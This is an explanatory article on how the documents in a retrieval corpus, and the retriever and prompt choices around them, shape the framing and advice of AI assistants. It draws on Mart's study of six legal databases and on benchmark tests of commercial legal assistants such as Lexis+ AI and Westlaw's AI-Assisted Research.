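# How the retrieval corpus shapes the framing and advice of AI assistants

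## How an assistant answers from a retrieval corpus, and what framing means

Many AI assistants search a collection of documents, called a retrieval corpus, before they answer a question. A law firm's assistant may search statutes and court decisions, a government chatbot its department's web pages, and a consumer chatbot the open web. Someone chooses what goes into the corpus, and that choice limits which facts the assistant can look up. It may also change what the answer tells the user to do and how it frames the matter, such as whether a tenant with a broken boiler reads first about the landlord's legal duty or about whom to write to.

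Assistants usually answer from a corpus through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). One program, the retriever, finds passages relevant to the question, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from the question and those passages. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), a paper by Facebook AI researchers that combined two kinds of memory. The first is parametric knowledge, which is what the model can produce from the facts and patterns that training leaves in its numerical weights. The second is a store of documents outside the model. The 2020 system used Wikipedia, as Johnston recounts for legal readers in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*. The researchers showed that replacing the store could update the information available to the system, so whoever replaces the documents can change the answers without changing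 the model.

*Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment*, a client note from the law firm Sidley, compares training data to a textbook that a student has read and put away, and retrieved material to the facts printed on the exam paper. A lawyer who asks a retrieval-based tool about the notice requirements in a contract types only the question, and the system fetches the contract and perhaps the firm's internal playbook. According to the note, "The user does not see that retrieval, but it drives the response."

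### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a developer collects the documents, converts them to clean text and cuts them into passages, often called chunks. The crudest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (words or fragments of words). It is fast, but it can cut a thought in half, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. In a statute, for example, a duty can land in one passage and its exception in another. Cutting can even destroy the answer to a question, so *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) records whether the correct answer survives when documents are split into passages of 80 to 140 tokens.

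Next the developer indexes the passages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of index. A keyword index matches exact terms, so it works well for names and section numbers. The other kind stores each passage's embedding, a list of numbers that places it close to passages with similar meanings, so it can match a paraphrase. The relevant provision of English law places a duty on "the lessor" to maintain "installations" for "space heating and heating water", and contains neither *boiler* nor *landlord*. If the tenant asked about a landlord who won't mend a boiler, a pure keyword search would presumably rank other tenants' complaints well above the law.

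The system may rewrite or expand a question before searching. Adding "repairing covenant" to tenants' questions will fetch different passages than adding "portable heater", and Tang and colleagues warn that the retriever will match the added words whether or not the corpus supports them.

The retriever then scores the passages against the query, and a second program, a reranker, may reorder the best of them. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call this selection "the primary decision-making component of a RAG system". That seems right, since a passage that isn't selected can't affect the answer. The system puts the selected passages into the prompt, the text from which the generator writes its answer. The simple template in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) consists of an instruction to answer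 from the context, followed by five passages and then the question.

In newer, "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for, which source to try and when to stop. This moves some choices from the designer to the model, but the model can still fetch only from sources that somebody connected.

### Where human choices enter

The most obvious choice in building a corpus is which documents to include, but including a document does not guarantee that the retriever will find it. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public law exams, compared a corpus of federal law with one that also held Bavarian law, keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. The retriever mostly failed to surface the Bavarian law. The share of relevant state-law provisions among the first ten results rose from zero to only 4.31%.

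The choice of passages given to the model, and the instructions that accompany them, can greatly affect an answer even when the corpus stays the same. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added factually sound but one-sided documents to a corpus and tested 210 controversial questions. A separate model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. With the largest number of supportive documents added, and the top five results passed to the model unchanged, the average score was +0.373. It fell to +0.153 when the researchers instead passed on two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral from the same corpus. Keeping the original five but telling the model to weigh both sides gave +0.256. Combining the balanced selection with that instruction gave +0.024.

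With opposing documents, the instruction alone reduced the tilt even less (from −0.325 to −0.291), since it can't add documents the retriever didn't return. The balanced selection removed nearly all of the tilt.

Instructions also determine how far a model may use its parametric knowledge. Yang and colleagues told the generator to use only the retrieved documents. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, gave the model eight documents, each trimmed to 1,200 characters, and invited it to use its own knowledge as well. The first kind of system would presumably follow its corpus more closely. Even the second kind may not fill gaps in the corpus, because retrieved statutes can displace case law that the model could have recalled without retrieval.

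### Framing is not error

The standard definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (1993), he described it as picking out certain parts of a situation and giving them extra salience, so that the audience is more likely to notice them, find them meaningful or remember them. The selection promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Because it can promote a remedy, framing affects advice as well as tone. Omissions also matter, because readers can hardly weigh an alternative they never see.

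Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that shows how much framing can change people's choices without any false statement. Subjects were asked to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. When they were told that one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble, but only 22 percent did when told that the same programme would let 400 die.

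Readers can find a factual error by checking a statement against the world, but to assess framing they need to compare the answer with what else it could have included. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in political news as "informational bias", where each claim may be accurate but the choice of facts distorts the picture. Ordinary quality measures miss this bias. For example, a faithfulness score measures whether an answer agrees with the retrieved passages, so an answer that accurately repeats five one-sided passages will score well.

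The line between framing and factual error can blur. Section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985, the provision about heating, does not cover homes in Wales let under an "occupation contract", which separate Welsh legislation governs. An answer that leads with section 11 for a tenant in one of these homes is therefore wrong rather than oddly framed.

### An invented example: three answers about broken heating

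Suppose a tenant in England writes that the heating broke a week ago and asks what to do. The same model answers three times, each time instructed to use only the retrieved passages. The tenant and the answers are invented, but the sources behind the answers are real.

The first corpus holds sections 11 to 17 of the 1985 Act, published under the heading *Repairing obligations*. An assistant using this corpus answers, "Your landlord must keep the heating in repair and proper working order. This duty is part of most leases of under seven years, and a clause making you pay for the repair normally has no effect. If your landlord is in breach, a court may order the work."

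The second corpus holds *Getting repairs done if you're renting privately*, a guide from the advice charity Citizens Advice. The assistant answers, "Write to your landlord now and keep a copy. Take photos, save your messages and keep paying your rent, because arrears could lead to eviction. If the cold is making you ill, report it to the council's environmental health department."

The third holds posts from a MoneySavingExpert forum thread, *rented house no boiler and told no repair for two weeks*. The assistant answers, "Two weeks isn't unreasonable for a new boiler. Heat the room you use most, ideally with an oil-filled radiator, which is cheaper to run than a fan heater. You could ask your landlord to help with the extra cost, but they may refuse."

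| | Housing statute | Charity's guide | Tenants' forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | The landlord's duty | A task for the tenant | Reassurance about the delay |
| Verbs | "must", "may order" | "write", "keep", "report" | "heat", "could ask" |
| First recommended action | None before court | Write to the landlord | Heat one room |
| Left out | Notice, evidence, rent, the council, keeping warm | The Act behind the duty, keeping warm | The duty, evidence, rent, the council |

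The framing is clearer in the verbs than in the openings. In the statute's version, the landlord and the court take all the actions, and the tenant mostly has a right. The guide's version is a series of instructions to the tenant. In the forum's version, the problem becomes how to get through living in a cold house, and any help from the landlord depends on the landlord's generosity.

None of the answers directly contradicts another. The closest they come is the remark about two weeks, which is a judgment about what counts as reasonable. Citizens Advice sets no deadline either, and says only that a landlord should fix a boiler sooner than a leaky tap. But the omissions could do harm. The housing charity Shelter warns in *Withholding rent for repairs* that a landlord can take steps to evict a tenant who stops paying, even while the boiler is broken. The first and third answers don't give this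 warning to a tenant who may be angry and out of pocket.

A good model with looser instructions would probably add some of the missing material from what it learned in training, so the differences in practice may well be smaller than these.

### When a change of emphasis is justified

Whether a shift towards legal duty is a fault depends on what the tenant needs. If the tenant had asked, "Can my landlord make me pay for the new boiler?", the statute's opening would be the best of the three, because the duty applies and the tenant needs to know it. If the message had been about tonight, with a baby in the flat, the radiator should come near the top because the law would be less urgent.

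Corpus-induced bias is a systematic slant that the corpus causes and the question does not justify. A single answer that leads with the law is little evidence of such a slant, but it would be evidence if the answers to a hundred varied questions all led with the law.

The charity Shelter changes its emphasis to suit its readers. Its page for professionals, *heating hot water and power problems*, cites section 11 and sets out what the landlord must do. Its page for the public, *How to report repairs to a private landlord or agent*, offers practical steps and a template message to fill in. If a developer indexed only the professional pages and then opened the assistant to tenants, it would give them the professional emphasis when they needed the practical one, even though everything it said came from a trustworthy charity.

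Any answer of finite length has to select what to include, so there is no unframed answer to measure against. A workable standard for what a question justifies is what a competent adviser with access to all three corpora would put first for this person. Advisers will disagree in borderline cases. When Lai and colleagues had five people judge whether particular facts slanted a news story, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and agreement about legal advice is unlikely to be much higher.

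### Attributing a difference to the corpus

To show that the corpus caused a difference, researchers have to replace the corpus while keeping the model, instructions, questions, retriever settings and number of passages the same. This is called a corpus swap test. Researchers test other parts of the pipeline the same way. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* changed only how documents were split, so any difference had to come from the splitting.

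Even then, a single pair of answers proves little, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently when asked twice. Ning asked the same system 400 factual questions, first with a small slice of a web corpus and then with a slice seven times as large, and collected two answers to each question in each condition. The answers disagreed in meaning in 21.1% of pairs drawn from different slices and in 10.9% of pairs drawn from the same slice. Only the difference of about 10 points counts as an effect of the corpus, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have roughly doubled the estimate.

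The remaining difference was concentrated in 40 of the 400 questions, where the system gave one answer both times with the small corpus and a different one both times with the large. Asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it named the *Devastator* both times with the small corpus and the *Executor* both times with the large. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so a developer watching that figure would have noticed little.

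Most answers stayed the same even though the two corpora supplied, on average, only 1.19 documents in common out of eight. Advice may be less stable. A factual question usually has one answer, which the model may already know, while the tenant's question has several defensible openings and the facts don't favor any one of them. There appears to be no controlled study of the exact shift in the tenant example, from practical steps to legal duty.

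A swap test shows that the corpus as a whole changed the answers, but not which document was responsible or whether the change was justified. Statutes and forum posts differ in length and vocabulary as well as outlook, so part of the effect may come from how easily the retriever matches them.

Comparing two finished products gives weaker evidence. If one legal assistant leads with duties and its rival leads with checklists, their libraries differ, but their models, hidden instructions, ranking methods and number of retrieved passages probably differ too. Either company may also change any of these between tests. As the balancing experiment showed, passage selection and instructions can shift answers without any change to the corpus. A product comparison does show a buyer how each assistant answers that week. To attribute the difference to the library, someone would have to load one product's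 documents into the other, which normally requires the vendor's cooperation.

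## One search in six legal databases

Susan Nevelow Mart's *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017) tested whether six legal databases return the same cases when searching nearly the same documents. The big American databases all hold the federal courts' published decisions, so Mart limited each search to one court's published cases. Differences in the results would then have little to do with one database holding cases that another lacked. Student assistants ran fifty searches in the six databases, and the first ten cases for each search overlapped little from one database to another.

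The databases returned lists of cases and wrote no answers. In the terms of a RAG system, the study tested retrievers without generators.

### Fifty searches and 3,000 results

The study grew out of a 2013 talk for which Mart searched four databases for *right to receive information*, the name of a small doctrine in American constitutional law. Of the 40 results, 28 appeared on only one list. Google Scholar returned famous Supreme Court decisions, many of them about free speech. Lexis Advance's list began with *Celotex v. Catrett* and *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, leading cases on when a court may decide a dispute without a trial. Fastcase's list included disputes with the tax authorities.

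The full study used data from 2015. She chose the two long-established and most expensive databases, Westlaw and Lexis Advance, and four newer ones, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. Each search was a string of keywords that included at least one legal phrase or concept. One example was *administrative search 4th amendment warrant requirement*. She aimed for "medium-good" searches, the kind a lawyer might start with after a little thought.

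Every search had to return at least ten cases in all six databases. To meet this condition, the team changed the court fifteen times, revised three searches and discarded two, so the findings may not hold for questions on which few cases exist. The collections matched closely. Their coverage starts in different years, but all six include the published federal cases since 1933, and only two of the 3,000 results were older.

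On average, 40% of the cases in a database's top ten appeared in no other database's top ten. Another 25% appeared in two databases, 15% in three and 9.5% in four. About 7%, or less than one case per search, appeared in all six. (Mart's 2018 ABA Journal article, *Results may vary in legal research databases*, gives 7% for all six databases in one passage and for five or six in another.) Westlaw and Lexis Advance overlapped by only 28%, so if two colleagues ran the same search, one in each product, about seven of each colleague's first ten cases would be missing from the other's.

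Counting only the top ten results exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. A case that one database ranked third and the others ranked eleventh counted as unique, although a reader who read past the tenth result would have found it in all of them.

### How many results were relevant

Mart gave the assistants a short description of the legal problem behind each search. For the search *special relationship constitutional duty protect public from crime*, they looked for cases about when a special relationship obliges state officials to protect a particular member of the public. They then judged whether a lawyer would definitely save each case for a closer reading, probably save it, or discard it. A case counted as relevant if it could help with the problem in any way, even by analogy.

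| Database | Relevant cases in the top ten | Relevant cases in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 67.0% | 77.6% |
| Lexis Advance | 57.0% | 64.4% |
| Fastcase | 44.7% | 49.2% |
| Google Scholar | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Ravel | 40.5% | 43.8% |
| Casetext | 39.7% | 45.0% |

Each of the five assistants judged ten searches, and all five judged a common set of five searches so that Mart could measure how far they agreed. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.50, so the rating of any single case is not very reliable. The gap between Westlaw and the newer products is more reliable, because the same assistant judged all six lists for a given search and a strict judge would have marked down every database alike. But the assistants ran the searches themselves, so they presumably knew which product had returned each case, and a product's reputation could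 have influenced their ratings.

The percentages also give every relevant case equal weight. Mart concedes that a list of only the two most important cases in a field might serve a lawyer better than a list of eight less important ones. Ranking the cases by importance would have required an expert in each area of law.

The relevance ratings change what the 40% figure means. Mart suggests that the unique cases may reflect each database's "worldview". That is at least possible for Westlaw, because most of its unique cases were relevant. Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2023) gives its share of unique cases as 43%, and the ABA Journal article puts its share of cases that were both unique and relevant at just over 33%. For the four newer databases, the share that was both unique and relevant averaged only 12%, so most of the cases that only they returned were irrelevant. Irrelevant cases are better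 described as the result of a poor search than as another view of the law.

The databases also differed in the age and number of the cases they returned. Nearly 20% of Google Scholar's results dated from 1921 to 1978, while Fastcase and Westlaw had the largest share of newer cases, about 67%. Age had no statistically significant correlation with relevance. The median search returned 1,000 cases in Lexis Advance and 70 in Fastcase. Mart reports that average relevance stayed fairly constant as the number of results grew, but her averages for some products fit this claim poorly. Ravel's average relevance rating fell from 2.47 for searches with under 100 results to 1.35 for searches with over 2,000.

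### What the comparison isolates

Mart's study was roughly a corpus swap test in reverse. It compared different search products on much the same cases, so the differences she found came from how each product searched rather than which cases it held. The products differed in which cases they matched to the search words, as well as in how they ranked them. For one search about juries and criminal sentences, the six databases returned between 25 and 1,730 cases from the same court.

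However, how a database searches depends partly on what it holds. Westlaw's ranking uses its publisher's additions to the cases, including editors' summaries and subject headings, and records of how users have handled each document. Mart believes that Westlaw and Lexis also use their different collections of legal commentary to choose which cases to show. If so, the text of a case may be identical in both products while the rest of each vendor's library affects whether users see it. Any comparison of the AI assistants now built on Westlaw and Lexis would need to account for this, because giving both assistants the same cases would not make them retrieve alike.

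The products also change over time. When Mart repeated the *right to receive information* search in 2016, seven of Lexis Advance's ten results were new, though all seven cases had been in the database in 2013. All ten of Fastcase's results were new, and only two of those cases were newer than the first search. Google Scholar returned the same ten cases in a different order.

### Indexes and the shape of legal thought

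Long before online search, legal scholars worried that the tools lawyers use to find cases steer their thinking. In the 1890s the West publishing company began sorting the points of law in court decisions into a numbered outline, the Key Number System, which lawyers used to look up cases by subject. A lawyer whose problem fitted no heading could have trouble finding cases about it, and might come to think of the problem in terms of the nearest heading. The law librarian Robert Berring discussed how West's categories influenced the profession in *Legal Research and the World of Thinkable Thoughts* (2000).

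In an earlier article, from 1987, Berring wrote that full-text search freed researchers from having to fit their thoughts into an existing structure. Mart recounts that Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic later found this freedom partly illusory. She also cites F. Allan Hanson, who noted in 2002 that West's index had sometimes hindered researchers in developing fields such as civil rights more than it helped them. In *Electronically Manufactured Law* (2008), Kuh argued that the move from print to electronic research deserved attention because it might affect the law itself.

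Most of this literature consists of arguments rather than measurements, but Custer (2010), in *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts versus the Facts of Empirical Research*, surveyed practitioners and law faculty and concluded that West's index still had "some viability" but needed to widen its coverage. Although such a survey can show whether lawyers find an index useful, it can't easily identify the ideas that the index kept them from thinking of.

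Mart applies the older argument to search engines. The subject categories in Westlaw and Lexis follow a nineteenth-century outline of the law, which divides contracts, for example, into formation, performance, breach and so on. She suggests in the ABA Journal that these products may therefore do better on settled topics than on new ones such as cybersecurity, where the newer databases might be worth trying. Her guess is reasonable but has little support, because the study did not compare old topics with new ones and the newer databases' unique cases were less often relevant.

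Some evidence also suggests that the old categories help. In an earlier study, Mart found that 61.7% of the results from West's largely human-made subject headings were relevant, compared with 36.7% for Lexis's largely computer-made ones. She speculates that this indexing may also explain Westlaw's lead in the 2015 data. An index could help lawyers find more of the right cases while also keeping them within familiar categories, so removing it to broaden their searches might leave them with considerably fewer of the right cases.

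### Whether the first results frame the research

In the ABA Journal, Mart writes that the divergent results "will frame the rest of your research in a very different way". Her study did not measure this, since the assistants only rated cases and no one used the results to write a memo or advise a client.

The claim holds only if lawyers rely heavily on the first page of results. Mart cites figures showing that the first page of Google results gets 92% of the traffic, but the habits of ordinary web users are weak evidence about lawyers with a case to win. She also cites an experiment by Stefan Krieger and Katrina Fischer Kuh in which one legal researcher entered ten searches in seven minutes, and a person who works like that is not much bound by the first list of results.

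The different cases would also have to support different conclusions. Judges on the same court often apply the same rule and cite the same precedents, so two lawyers could read ten different cases each and learn the same law. The assistants recorded whether a case was relevant, but not what it decided or which side it helped. Even if the first lists did support different conclusions, later research might remove the difference, since following the citations in almost any relevant case tends to turn up the leading decisions.

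A direct test would give comparable lawyers the same client's problem, assign them different databases and compare their advice. A 2018 study sponsored by Casetext had lawyers complete three research projects with Casetext's tool or with traditional research. Those using Casetext finished 24.5% faster on average and rated their results 21% more relevant (LawSites, 2018). Neither figure measures the content of the lawyers' advice. A LexisNexis vice president objected to the study's method and sponsorship. Casetext's chief executive stood by the study and offered LexisNexis a free account to run its own (Dewey B Strategic, 2018).

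No one appears to have fully replicated Mart's study with newer versions of the databases, and the Harvard Library Innovation Lab was still relying on her figures in 2023. The lab also describes a related comparison by researchers at the University of Cincinnati, who searched for cases on antitrust and market power. Westlaw and Lexis returned the field's classic cases, while a statistical analysis of the words in a large collection of cases found less famous decisions that practitioners nonetheless considered influential. This comparison comes closer to showing a difference in framing than a count of overlapping cases does, because it concerns the kind of case a reader sees first, but it covers only one area of law.

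So Mart's claim is plausible for a hurried lawyer but unproven for a careful one. It is probably stronger for an AI assistant, because a lawyer can skim ten cases, reject six and search again, while someone using a simple RAG system may never see the list of results.

### The call for vendors to explain their rankings

Mart asks database companies for "algorithmic accountability", by which she means telling users in general terms what a search system favors, how it classifies documents and what it filters out. She argues that companies can do this without giving away trade secrets, because a researcher can benefit from knowing that a product favors recent or often-cited cases without seeing its code.

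In one of her examples, the search *agency follows clear congressional intent*, limited to one federal court in Michigan, returned 2,920 cases in Westlaw if the researcher selected the court first, but only 4 if the researcher searched first and filtered afterwards. In Lexis Advance, both methods returned 338 cases. A lawyer who filtered afterwards in Westlaw would have had no reason to suspect that thousands of other results existed.

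Some vendors responded. Mart reports in the ABA Journal that LexisNexis published an explanation of filtering by court after she asked about it. Fastcase went further and let users adjust the ranking with sliders. Robert Ambrogi, a lawyer who covers legal technology for Above the Law, lists seven factors they could change, including how authoritative a case is and how often other users read, print or email it. In 2019 representatives of Bloomberg Law, Fastcase, Lexis Advance and Westlaw contributed to an article on how their searches work, according to Jenkins Law Library's *Understanding Legal Search Algorithms*.

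ROSS Intelligence, a rival legal research company that was not part of the study, quoted the study's results in *The Real "Black Box" Dilemma of Legacy Legal Research Tools*, a blog post attacking older products.

Mart relied on customers, not a legal duty, to press for disclosure ("We are the market"), and they got only part of what she asked for. By 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab could list many of the factors in the Westlaw and Lexis rankings, such as citations, the closeness of search terms and a case's "landmarkness", but not how much each counted. Without the weights, a lawyer can't tell whether a case is missing from the first page because it is old, because few courts cite it or because it uses different words.

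## Commercial legal assistants built on different libraries

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and its rival LexisNexis now sell assistants that write answers to legal questions as well as listing documents. In 2024 Thomson Reuters offered two such assistants with different libraries. AI-Assisted Research searched primary law (statutes, regulations and court decisions). Ask Practical Law AI searched only practice guidance, the notes and checklists that lawyers write to explain how to handle a task. Comparing the two was therefore a good way to check whether a library of guidance makes answers focus less on legal rules and more on practical steps.

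Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested both, together with Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered without looking anything up. They wanted to check vendors' promises that retrieval would prevent hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. They ran the tests from March to May 2024, so the results describe early products and are a poor guide to what lawyers can buy now. They measured whether answers were right and properly supported, but did not measure framing.

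### 202 questions

The team publicly registered 202 questions before the main tests so that it could not choose questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, such as "What are the four fair use factors?" Seventy had answers that depended on the court or the date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One false-premise question asked for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

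The researchers graded every answer by hand. A correct answer was true and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question. A grounded answer cited legal documents that applied to the question and supported its main statements. This standard for groundedness is stricter than the usual faithfulness score, because an answer that accurately repeats a passage about the wrong state's law still fails.

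An answer was accurate if it was correct and grounded. It was incomplete if it was a refusal, an irrelevant reply or a correct statement without citations. It was a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Assistant | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
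| Lexis+ AI | Primary law, treatises and practice guidance | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Primary law, with Westlaw's summaries and subject index | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Practice guidance | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | Nothing | 49% | 8% | 43% |

Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because so many of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, its rate was 46%, about the same as Westlaw's 44% and far higher than Lexis+ AI's 21%.

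### Questions that practice guides can answer

Magesh and colleagues attribute the many incomplete answers from Ask Practical Law AI to its smaller library, and the results for individual tasks mostly fit that explanation. Twenty questions asked how one Supreme Court decision had treated an earlier one, and the assistant answered all twenty incompletely. Writers of practice guides have little reason to trace how two customs or contract cases from the 1920s relate. Another twenty questions asked for well-established legal rules, which guides often restate. The assistant answered 17 of these accurately, compared with 11 for Westlaw's assistant, which could search the law itself, and all twenty for Lexis+ AI. With only twenty questions in each group, the exact size of the gap between 0 and 17 accurate answers means little, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

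Westlaw's assistant gave incomplete answers to nine of ten questions about the year of a decision and nine of ten about who wrote the opinion. Westlaw's library contains the cases, so missing documents can't explain these gaps. The product's own limits probably account for some of them. Thomson Reuters' *Skill*, a help page from April 2025, lists questions about particular documents among those that AI-Assisted Research did not support.

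The wording of a refusal could change the score too. For false-premise questions, the graders accepted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct, because it made clear to the user that the search had found nothing, but they marked a plain refusal to provide information as incomplete. Ask Practical Law AI was marked incomplete on all ten of the deliberately absurd questions. Different refusal wording might have raised its score considerably with no change to the library.

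### Whether the answers differ in framing

The paper quotes twenty wrong answers at some length, ten from Westlaw's assistant, six from Lexis+ AI and four from Ask Practical Law AI. Eight of the Westlaw excerpts and five of the Lexis excerpts name a court decision, but none of the Ask Practical Law AI excerpts do. They state a rule, sometimes with a section number, and cite a guide such as *Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA): Exceptions and Defenses*. The Westlaw excerpts present law as what particular courts decided in particular disputes, while the Ask Practical Law AI excerpts present it as a settled set of rules.

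That is a difference in framing, but none of the four excerpts includes practical steps, such as filing, checking or sending something.

When asked about dying declarations (statements by a person who expects to die soon), Ask Practical Law AI answered that lawyers commonly use the relevant rule of evidence in homicide prosecutions but that it could in theory apply to any case. The rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so the answer presented a legal limit as a description of what lawyers usually do. Drawing on a library about legal practice may have caused this error, but the paper does not reproduce the guide's wording, and the model may have made the change by itself.

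In another excerpt, the answer did not adopt the viewpoint of the guides it drew on. Ask Practical Law AI answered a question about the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from three guides about employee benefits, including one for employers on health plans after the fall of *Roe v. Wade*. The answer did not mention employers or benefits. It stated the constitutional test as current law, although all three guides discuss the Supreme Court's decision to abandon it. Lexis+ AI, which could draw on court decisions, made the same mistake in a trial run before the main study.

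The most suggestive example is a bar exam question that asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depends on the law of negligence. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved guides to motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, so it treated a question about whether the airline might be liable as one about how a type of motion works. Magesh and colleagues think the system failed to identify the legal issue before it searched. A library organised around lawyers' tasks would presumably make this mistake more likely, because many more of its documents match the name of the motion than the facts of the crash.

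This evidence is thin. The researchers chose the excerpts to illustrate errors, so correct answers might look different, and the excerpts answer different questions. Few of the questions called for practical advice, since nearly all asked what the law is rather than what a client should do. The team has released about half of its questions with the answers, which could be coded for framing, but no one appears to have published such an analysis.

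### Why the library is only one suspect

Differences in framing could come from something other than the libraries. Westlaw's assistant appeared to run on GPT-4, but the vendors of the other two disclosed little about their models or hidden instructions. The researchers gave the commercial products only the questions but told GPT-4 to avoid hedging and to cite case law, so a confident, case-heavy answer from GPT-4 partly reflects that prompt.

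The products' answers also differed in length. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's averaged 350 words, Lexis+ AI's 219 and Ask Practical Law AI's 175. A longer answer has more room for errors, but also for exceptions, deadlines and next steps, which a short answer may omit even if the product's library covers them.

The causes of the errors also suggest that the library was not the main problem. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of the hallucinations from Westlaw's assistant and only 28% of those from Lexis+ AI, while poor retrieval contributed to 20% and 47%, respectively. Westlaw's assistant often retrieved a relevant case but misread it, for example by treating a defendant's announcement as the court's ruling. It also seemed to remove citations to overruled cases while keeping the statements that came from them. Readers then saw a rule with no case cited for it, which adding more primary law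 to the library would not have fixed.

In August 2026, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli reported tests of eight legal RAG systems on two collections, the European Union's data protection regulation and a French-language civil law. The best systems hallucinated in under 10% of responses and the worst in nearly half, so how a system is built seems to matter a great deal even when the documents are the same.

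For a while, Thomson Reuters customers could run an approximate corpus swap test themselves. According to the April 2025 help page, a user of CoCounsel, the company's general legal assistant, could type a question and then change the source from AI-Assisted Research to Ask Practical Law AI before sending it. The user could therefore ask both assistants the same question, though the model and instructions could have changed along with the source. Researchers working outside commercial products have more control, and some have changed the legal texts while keeping the model fixed.

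### A warning that one assistant left out

A small comparison from February 2025 bears more directly on advice. Three law librarians put three questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, and presented the results to the Southern California Association of Law Libraries. LawSites reported on the meeting from a recording and slides.

All three products correctly answered a question about a filing deadline, which was ten days. They also named the right standard for when a party in California appeals a decision on class certification, which determines whether a lawsuit can go ahead on behalf of a whole group. But California also has a "death knell" doctrine, under which a party who loses on class certification must appeal immediately. A lawyer who knows the standard but not the doctrine could wait too long and lose the right to appeal.

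Lexis+ AI did not mention the doctrine. Westlaw's answer mentioned it in a list, where the librarian Cindy Guyer thought a researcher might overlook it. Vincent put it in a section on exceptions and limitations, much as a practice guide would. This difference in framing matters to a client because, although each answer was right about the law, only some made clear that there was something urgent to do.

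The libraries don't obviously explain the pattern. LexisNexis had said its assistant had access to practice guidance, where one would expect to find such a warning, yet only its answer lacked one. Perhaps the retriever missed the warning, or the model left it out.

The librarians' remaining question was whether employees can sue under a California law on leave after a reproductive loss, which had been in force for about a year. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw found no explicit right to sue, but Vincent found one, relying on a regulation the other two had missed and on what one librarian called "an arguable assumption" about the statute. That one extra document may have changed the advice from "you probably can't sue" to "you can". The librarian Mark Gediman would not say which answer was right, and warned that the same system gives a slightly different answer each time.

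Vincent also let users untick sources and regenerate the answer from the rest. Guyer liked this because some of the secondary sources (commentary and other material about the law) were irrelevant. A lawyer could also use this feature to check whether an answer's emphasis depends on one document, though it would take several runs to distinguish that document's effect from ordinary variation between answers.

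### Legal databases against the open web

*VLAIR* (October 2025), a legal research report by the evaluation company Vals AI, compared assistants whose sources differed more obviously. Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage are specialist legal tools, which often search only their own databases. ChatGPT searched the open web. Lawyers answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI.

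Six large law firms helped supply 200 questions about American law with reference answers, and Vals AI later discarded one question because of an error. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, authoritativeness (the quality of the citations) for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

| | Accuracy | Authoritativeness |
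|---|---|---|
| Three legal tools (average) | 80% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70% |
| Lawyers | 71% | Below all four AI products |

Using the open web seems to have weakened ChatGPT's citations without making its answers less accurate. ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal tools on five of the ten question types. Its citations scored higher than theirs on only one type, questions that needed the latest information, where a web search has an obvious advantage over a closed database.

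Some answers differed in content as well as in footnotes. One question asked where to find the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions and how much a donor can give to a political action committee. The legal tools gave the figure of $5,000 a year, while ChatGPT suggested checking the Federal Election Commission's website or other official sources. ChatGPT's answer was worse because it left out the number the user had asked for. It is not an example of the shift from law to practical steps, though it resembles one.

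The design of the test probably hid other differences in framing. Each question came with an instruction such as "Search federal primary law to answer this question", which pushed every assistant towards the same kind of source. The scoring did too, because evaluators gave full marks for authoritativeness only to answers that cited the sources in the reference answer, usually statutes and cases. An answer based on an excellent practice guide would have lost points even if a client would have found it more useful. Vals AI suspects that the lawyers lost points in a similar way, because they wrote shorter, more commercially focused answers that left out parts of the reference answer.

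When ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment or law, it said so but still answered from its training, which sometimes earned partial credit. An assistant that must stick to its database can't do this, so some of the apparent value of the open web may come from looser instructions.

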